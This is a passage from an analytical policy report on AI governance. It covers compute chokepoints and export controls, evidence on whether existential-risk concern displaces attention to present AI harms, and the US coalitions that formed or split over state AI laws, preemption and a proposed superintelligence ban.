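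The conflict is more serious at some layers of the supply chain than at others. If the remedies that Vipra and Myers West propose helped AMD take half of Nvidia's market, a regulator could still count both companies' most advanced chips at the factory, because TSMC makes them all. More competition among cloud companies would make monitoring more laborious, because more companies would have to report. The greatest threat to this kind of regulation would be a second complete supply chain, with its own factories and its own equivalent of ASML's machines. Antitrust is unlikely to produce one, because a new factory costs more than $20 billion and ASML's technology took decades to develop. A government that has lost access to the existing chain has much more reason to build one.

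Companies at the chokepoints can also influence the governments that want to use those chokepoints. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes investigations of Nvidia in the United States, Europe and China. French officials raided its offices in 2023, and the US Department of Justice sent it a subpoena in 2024, but these efforts have largely stalled. China dropped its case after trade agreements with the United States. Kirkwood argues that governments may give up on such cases because their own AI plans depend on Nvidia's chips. She infers this from the governments' industrial policies and has no direct evidence of why particular cases stalled. If governments also came to rely on Nvidia to enforce safety rules, they would have another reason to drop cases against it.

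Vipra and Myers West noticed the tension in 2023. They cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted the US to allow chip sales only to companies that could show they used AI safely and ethically. At the time, Suleyman ran Inflection AI, in which Nvidia had invested. Vipra and Myers West also criticised people who recommend export controls to reduce existential risk while ignoring nearer harms. But the two sides do talk to each other, and Vipra and Myers West thank Heim, among others, for feedback.

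Sastry and colleagues themselves give some of the strongest arguments against governing AI through compute. They call it a "double-edged sword" and warn that it could violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Reports on what customers do with rented computers could expose private information and trade secrets. Hackers or a leader planning a coup could gain control of a switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would stop any one of them from acting alone, but would give each a veto over new technology. Companies might also capture the regulator and use its power against their rivals.

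They recommend exempting consumer devices and small-scale computing, which is feasible because AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also want judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and a review of the rules at least once a year. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts, but they offer much less protection against a government that ignores its courts, and such a government would inherit the technical controls.

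Their claim that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed" is true if computation includes every phone and office computer. For AI compute, the claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 71 per cent. A new regulator would therefore share control with the few companies that already have it, or take it from them, rather than centralise widely dispersed control.

### Export controls and efficiency

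US export controls on China are the largest test so far of whether a government can regulate AI through its supply chain. The United States barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and Nvidia responded with slower versions. The Dutch government required ASML to get permission before maintaining or repairing certain machines there, so the controls could also affect equipment China had already bought.

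The effect of the controls is hard to judge. China's three main contract chipmakers had 8.5 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to United Daily News' *China's three big foundries had 8.5% of the market in Q2* (2026). But their share could have fallen simply because TSMC sold so many more AI chips, and SMIC's sales rose by 20 per cent in a single quarter. The figures are also weak evidence about the advanced chips that the controls were meant to deny China.

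Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier, as DeepSeek's cheap model and Xiaomi's recent scores suggest. More efficient training may be part of the reason. Vipra and Myers West cite an OpenAI estimate that training a model to a 2012 level of performance took 44 times less compute in 2020 than in 2012. At that rate, matching a model that now requires 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in about five years. The rate for today's language models may be quite different.

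As AI becomes more efficient, compute controls weaken more for a fixed level of ability than for the frontier, where costs keep rising. A government can still use compute to find the company with the most capable model, which helps if the danger comes from that company. But if the danger is that many people could use AI to make a weapon, the controls delay it by only a few years.

Sastry and colleagues warned that controls would encourage smuggling, the use of foreign clouds, and investment in a Chinese supply chain without American involvement. The US government has also been inconsistent. Kirkwood reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained to Trump about the controls, and that the administration relaxed them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Selling permission may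 benefit the Treasury and Nvidia, but it does little for safety if the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, and it makes the controls less credible if the chips are not dangerous.

### Public compute, several democracies and narrow rules

Public compute is one proposal for reducing dependence without giving up oversight. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) loosely defines it as using government funds to give particular groups access to compute. For example, researchers trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Such projects can give universities some independence from industry, and they don't make monitoring harder, because the government knows what it has bought.

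The main problem with public compute is its small scale. In 2023 Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer, and OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is roughly forty times that. Governments also buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. According to Vipra and Myers West, the original plan for the US National AI Research Resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with large cloud companies. Public compute can therefore support research that companies neglect, but it won't challenge the largest developers or Nvidia.

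Several democracies could instead build capacity together. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries should pool enough compute to make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible, without trying to produce everything themselves. This would help most at the level of ownership, because a group of countries with its own data centres could keep essential services running if an American company withdrew. The group would still need American and Taiwanese companies for new chips, and chip factories would remain few enough to monitor.

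The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act takes a related approach. According to Tech Policy Press, it has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. American companies now sell "sovereign" products to governments that worry about dependence. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI finds that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often shift the dependence instead of ending it. For example, a German company might run the data centre but still need Nvidia's chips and software updates.

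Pooling capacity also changes who can use compute to govern AI. If Europe, Japan and the United States each had enough compute to train frontier models, no single government could halt development. That would protect Europe and Japan from abuse of American power, but a safety rule would need all three to agree, and any government that hoped to gain from refusing could block it.

Rules limited to the largest training runs involve less of a conflict. A developer that planned to exceed a threshold would tell a regulator, test the model and report the results, and the government would need no power to switch off chips. Such a rule would apply to each developer directly, so it could work even if the supply chain became less concentrated, though a concentrated one would help inspectors check a developer's report against its cloud company's records. But the rule would not reduce dependence on Nvidia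 and the cloud companies, and the right threshold would keep changing. If legislators left it at 10²⁶, cheaper chips would gradually bring in smaller companies. If they raised it, more efficient training would let new models escape the rule despite being as capable as older ones it had covered.

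## Whether concern about one AI risk displaces another

Vipra and Myers West's complaint about some supporters of export controls is a mild version of a common charge. Many AI ethics researchers say that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects examples. In 2023 Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner, who was then at Human Rights Watch and later moved to the AI Now Institute, wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

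If concern about one AI risk displaces concern about another, the communities are competing for attention. But "attention" can mean what researchers work on, what the public worries about, or what governments and funders spend time and money on, and these can change independently. For example, voters might worry about biased algorithms as much as ever while a parliamentary committee uses its limited time to discuss extinction risk.

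### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to check each title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

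Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and 609 as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and found that, among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

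It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. But a tie between the camps counts against both parts and only once in the total. For each such tie, the percentages imply 0.735 ÷ 0.265, or 2.77, ties within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318, or 2.14, within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the published figure exactly, which suggests that the calculation leaves out everyone with a mixed record, who make up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. The division between specialists is real, because only about half of their ties would stay within one camp if they chose co-authors at random. But "over 80 per cent of collaborations" is misleading if it leaves out half of the regular authors.

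Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract attributes the 88.1 per cent figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results concern authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. However, when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide, because a few authors with many co-authors connect much of the network however it is labelled.

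The distances between researchers are also less striking than the headline figure. Paths of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

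None of this measures displacement, because two groups that rarely write together can both grow. Finding out whether one grows at the other's expense would require tracking people or grants between fields. The categories are also broad. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "testing", so many of the papers counted as safety research probably have little to do with catastrophe. None of the twelve conferences specialises in competition law or democracy, and much of the work on coups appears in reports that the study doesn't cover.

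The acknowledgements in the AI Now Institute's 2025 report are evidence of a different and closer tie. Brennan and colleagues list 51 people under "contributions and feedback", four of them from AI Now itself. Five others belong to the competition community: Ganesh Sitaraman and four people from the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project. The list also includes people from the trade union National Nurses United, the UC Berkeley Labor Center, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and the New York Civil Liberties Union. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute is the only person listed from an AI safety organisation, and nobody is from Freedom House, Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch.

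The list of people who gave feedback on the report depends on who was asked, and giving feedback isn't endorsement. Still, the list shows relationships that machine learning conference papers would miss, because union organisers and antitrust campaigners rarely write them. Both groups have an obvious reason to work with AI ethics researchers, since all three hold the same few companies responsible.

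### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across the groups.

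Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing (Study 1), how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter (Study 2), or all three (Study 3). The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. P is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted P because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few would look positive by chance.

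| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
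| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The only sign of distraction was in Study 2, where worry about present harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a real fall of 0.42. However, half of the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so British participants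 may have reacted differently.

The experiments are good evidence about whether reading a few headlines once distracts people from other AI risks, but critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so someone could give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice between causes, but the article concentrates on the ratings. The present harms it covers are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, so it doesn't show whether people became less worried about powerful companies or governments.

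In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and uses the study to argue that one worry about AI generally strengthens another. The experiments support this only weakly. Headlines about extinction clearly increased concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm in Study 1, but the increase in Study 3 was smaller and could be due to chance.

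Opinion polls from 2026 show both kinds of concern. In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many say the same about protecting workers. Warnings of extinction had been in the news for more than three years by then and had not replaced concern about jobs. But a poll can't show how worried people would have been about jobs without those warnings.

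The polls that ask about power mostly concern technology companies in general. In July YouGov asked 1,275 American adults about Big Tech, and 71 per cent said these companies had too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). Sixty-eight per cent supported using existing antitrust laws against them, and 3 per cent were opposed. The Little Tech Association, which wants to limit the power of Big Tech on behalf of smaller companies, paid for the poll. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports similar concern in a survey without such a sponsor, in which large majorities said that gaining more power was one of the main reasons AI companies encourage people to use AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from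 31 per cent a year earlier.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports on polls that asked American voters whether the government or technology companies concerned them more. In 2019, 58 per cent chose the government and 35 per cent chose technology companies. The balance has since shifted by 28 points, and more voters now choose the companies. This may not mean that one concern has replaced the other, because voters had to choose between the two, so one share could rise only if the other fell or fewer people were undecided. The order may be different when people can rate each concern separately. In the YouGov survey *Technology and Its Effects poll results*, 50 per cent were very concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance and 42 per cent about its effect on corporate power.

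Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls on the pace of AI, none of which mentions power in its question. In September CBS News found that 55 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and about a week later Quinnipiac University found 77 per cent. Quinnipiac's question included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which probably explains part of the gap. The question about Big Tech's power is vaguer. Someone who says these companies have too much power may be thinking of prices, privacy or elections, and may never have considered a coup.

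Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They work in advocacy and related fields, and want to know which messages persuade people to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that concern grows when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to draw many supporters away from campaigns about jobs or privacy.

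### What governments and funders act on

Critics can accept most of these findings, because they often worry more about official agendas and budgets than about public opinion. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, agree that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but think the effect on agendas, funding and regulation remains open. This is the power over agendas that Bachrach and Baratz described. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill a year, so one risk could displace another there even if voters worry about both.

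Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it helps companies focus public discussion on the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet

The second premise is that these effects distract from the real harm AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives also dominate policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and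 took the feature offline, so companies respond to present problems that threaten their reputation.

For the fourth effect, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. On the second premise, they argue that attention isn't always fixed and that a law against present harms may also reduce future ones. But they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a government worried about bias might pay for cleaner training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless.

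They are persuasive about causes, since several things that critics blame on talk of extinction have more obvious explanations. Their evidence that governments were not distracted is weaker. A few laws on deepfakes show that present harms still got some attention, but not how much they would have got without the talk of extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he has a stake in the answer.

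They also treat existential risk mainly as the risk of extinction, although philosophers usually count a permanent dystopia as well. This narrower view leaves out extreme power concentration. A warning that a company's executives might use AI to seize power is less likely to distract from Big Tech than a warning about runaway machines, because it gives people another reason to watch the same companies.

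The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain is a better example for critics. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. Their reply is reasonable, but civil servants who spend months preparing for one subject have less time for another. The House of Lords, however, warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

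Official documents can also be one-sided. Roytburg and Miller say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe. If they are right, policy reflects the division among researchers. But different bodies wrote these documents for different purposes, so a subject's absence from one of them is weak evidence that another subject displaced it.

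Early grant records don't show a loss of funding either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction became front-page news. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These are only two organisations, and the foundation may have decided on the grants before the news coverage. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing, so funding for ethics could have risen in dollars but fallen as a share of the total. Settling the question would require comparing budgets, staff and parliamentary time over several years, preferably between countries where talk of catastrophe became prominent at different times.

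Even if such a comparison found no displacement, it would not show that work on one risk helps with another, because the two could have no effect on each other. Campaigners could spend ten years fighting software that raises rents while auditors learn to detect secret loyalties, without either group helping or hindering the other. Ordinary work would make extreme concentration less likely only if it changed something that people seizing power depend on, such as control of compute or officials who cannot refuse.

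## Laws and campaigns on which the communities joined or split

In American politics between 2024 and 2026, people who feared that AI could cause human extinction sometimes campaigned for the same AI laws as people who feared monopolies, lost jobs or surveillance. At other times their demands conflicted, or one group thought the other was repeating the AI industry's publicity.

### California's SB 1047

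Large AI companies fought SB 1047, but the bill also divided people who wanted to regulate them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch such a model off.

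Supporters of SB 1047 came from more than one community. Three groups responded jointly to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024): the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which gave Economic Security California Action its own reason to support it. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) also names Elon Musk as a supporter, although he owns an AI company.

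Wiener used both safety and anti-corporate arguments. He told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill was meant to prevent, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that large models could make this easier. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that he called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

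The bill's opponents included the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, who warned that it would harm innovation, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that it would hurt university research and open models. Developers can't control what people do with a model that anyone can download, so the threat of liability might lead them to keep their models private.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by roughly three to one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone used a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

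This is close to how AI ethics researchers usually judge a system. Michigan's fraud detector, for example, falsely accused tens of thousands of people but would have fallen far below the bill's threshold. The safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about use come too late for a dangerous model, because nobody can enforce them on its users, let alone on the model. Each argument is reasonable for the harm it addresses, and a legislature could pass both kinds of law. Newsom had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks.

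His message may not include all his reasons. He also stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Some of the largest had lobbied against the bill.

### Transparency duties in California and New York

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's more modest second attempt. It requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain how they follow national and international standards, and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an off switch. It also protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe their employer is endangering lives or risking $1 billion in damage.

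These duties appeal to safety researchers, who want early warning of dangerous models, and to AI ethics researchers, who have long complained that companies hide how their systems work. But the law serves safety researchers much better. An employee in Gebru's position at Google, whose research concerned the harms of language models in general, might well get no protection from it, because those harms would be hard to present as an immediate threat to life or a billion-dollar loss. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty would have a stronger claim, though that doesn't settle whether such laws would hinder a coup.

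New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law. The act imposes safety, transparency and reporting duties on developers of large frontier models and takes effect in January 2027. Part of the industry still opposed it. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI companies and investors support, spent millions of dollars to defeat the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*.

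Wiener's second bill, SB 53, may have succeeded because it required less than his first. The two bills are unusually easy to compare because they had the same sponsor and went to the same governor, but the circumstances differed. Between the two, Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts, and Congress had come close to stopping states from regulating AI at all. Newsom was still willing to regulate AI after SB 53. In September 2026 he signed two more laws, which set up a framework for independent audits.

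### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to the federal budget bill. The freeze would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, testified against it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that warns about the risks of advanced AI, also opposed it, although it belongs to a community that usually criticizes Kak's. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was more concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

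They didn't have to agree on what the states should do with their powers. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1, a result that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists among the industry's setbacks. The margin overstates how many senators had opposed the idea all along. Even Ted Cruz, its leading champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

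The Trump administration then tried to get a similar result without a new law. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) responded that a president has no authority to abolish state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC made the same objection when the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as partly overridden. The objection is about who may make the rules, so it applies to state laws on catastrophic risk as well as those on privacy.

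Congress returned to the question in June 2026 with a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined a three-year freeze on state laws with audits of the leading AI companies every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze.

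One of the signatories was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had written an AI safety bill. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the bill died after the White House told Utah's senators that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator in his party's primary. His case shows that the dispute does not simply divide Republicans from Democrats.

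The industry's case for a single national rule is worth considering. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points to state laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they need to do it. Large companies can pay lawyers to resolve the conflict, but a small one may have to leave the state. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 is less persuasive, because $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

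A narrower federal bill could divide the opponents of preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In its original form, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would not affect state rules for organisations that use AI, laws that protect minors or laws that apply to every business. Safety groups would therefore lose much of what they had won in the states, while many of the laws that matter most to ethics and privacy groups would survive.

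Some people in the coalition might accept such a division of labour. At a debate in December 2026, Fiefia said that states should keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

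Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, she proposed to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version, which privacy groups may now find easier to support, would also address a safety community concern by making companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI.

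### The People's AI Action Plan

Groups can agree on a public statement more easily than on a law, because they don't have to settle the wording of a legal duty. On 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its AI Action Plan, more than 90 organisations, including unions, environmental justice groups and consumer groups, launched a rival People's AI Action Plan. According to the AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*, the coalition called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry".

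The competition community had its own reasons for joining. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* warned that unaccountable AI would deepen inequality and threaten free speech and access to reliable news. The groups in the alliance already worked together, and they didn't stop the White House. The plan's value to them may have been that it gave organisations working on wages, rents and electricity bills a way to take part. The AI Now Institute's road map for campaigners, published a few weeks earlier, had advised them to link AI to those subjects.

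The same road map helps explain why safety groups were not the obvious partners. It described the best-known stories about AI risk, including existential risk, as "often disconnected from people's material realities". (It said the same of bias when people treat it as a purely technical problem.)

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

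The statement listed several dangers, from lost jobs and civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign it without ranking them. The institute sought broad support again in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which warned against concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". A large teachers' union, an association of Christian leaders, a group of progressive Democrats and Bannon all signed it, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

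The alliance looked weaker when its members discussed details. At a conference the institute hosted in Washington in September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both attacked AI "oligarchs". But Sanders urged Trump to reach an agreement with China's president to slow AI down, while Bannon wanted to exclude China from every part of the AI industry and stop training Chinese students in technology. The New Republic describes an awkward silence in the room.

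Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a new cabinet-level agency. In November Sanders was still urging the incoming Democratic majority to impose a ban, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

### The People's AI Assembly

On 19 October 2026, critics of the industry filled Webster Hall in Manhattan for a different event, the People's AI Assembly. *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19* lists the AI Now Institute and the progressive media organisation More Perfect Union as hosts. The speakers included Lina Khan, New York's mayor Zohran Mamdani, and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. According to a summary on the AI Now Institute's press page, the crowd spilled onto the balconies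 and cheered Khan.

Interviewed two days later in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein called the resistance to AI a resistance to "oligarch power". TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* reports that Mamdani criticised the idea that only the people developing AI are fit to regulate it. He saw this as a way for companies to escape accountability without endangering their valuations. He had already banned AI in the city's elementary and middle schools, and he backed a wider moratorium on data centres.

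Khan's presence is good evidence that the ethics and competition communities now campaign together in public, but her remedies differ from Sanders's. In September she had called for authorities to enforce existing laws and hold AI companies liable for dangerous products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Two weeks before the assembly, she told ABC that the industry's attempts to regulate itself were "a proven failure", as ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports.

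### What agreement needed

A shared opponent helped unite the communities in all these cases, nearly always the same few companies or the politicians who wanted to free them from state rules. But SB 1047 had that opponent too, so hostility to Big Tech wasn't enough to unite everyone who distrusted it.

The successful laws and the defence of state powers also relied on procedural demands. If a company has to publish its safety plan, a union and a safety researcher can both read it for different reasons. To support SB 1047, groups also had to agree that computing power identified dangerous models and that developers should be held responsible for what those models did. Procedural demands don't always succeed, as Fiefia found in Utah, but a committee could approve his bill without settling how dangerous AI is.

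The superintelligence ban is an exception because it is much more than a procedural requirement. Like the other campaigns, though, it doesn't require supporters to agree on when superintelligence will arrive. An antitrust lawyer who expects it in fifty years gives up nothing by supporting a ban now. The same is not true of someone who thinks it will never exist. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, says the danger comes from "technofascists" and not from software, so she might see the statement calling for the ban as an advertisement for the companies.

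These patterns fit a handful of famous American cases, which are not a representative sample. Campaigners may have made many procedural demands that failed so early that nobody wrote about them. Signatures are also poor evidence of influence, because signing a letter takes little effort and nobody knows how many votes the letter from 203 lawmakers changed. None of these campaigns was mainly about government repression, so they provide little evidence about whether the coalition would hold if Congress wanted to limit what the police or the army could do with AI.

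### Licences and open models

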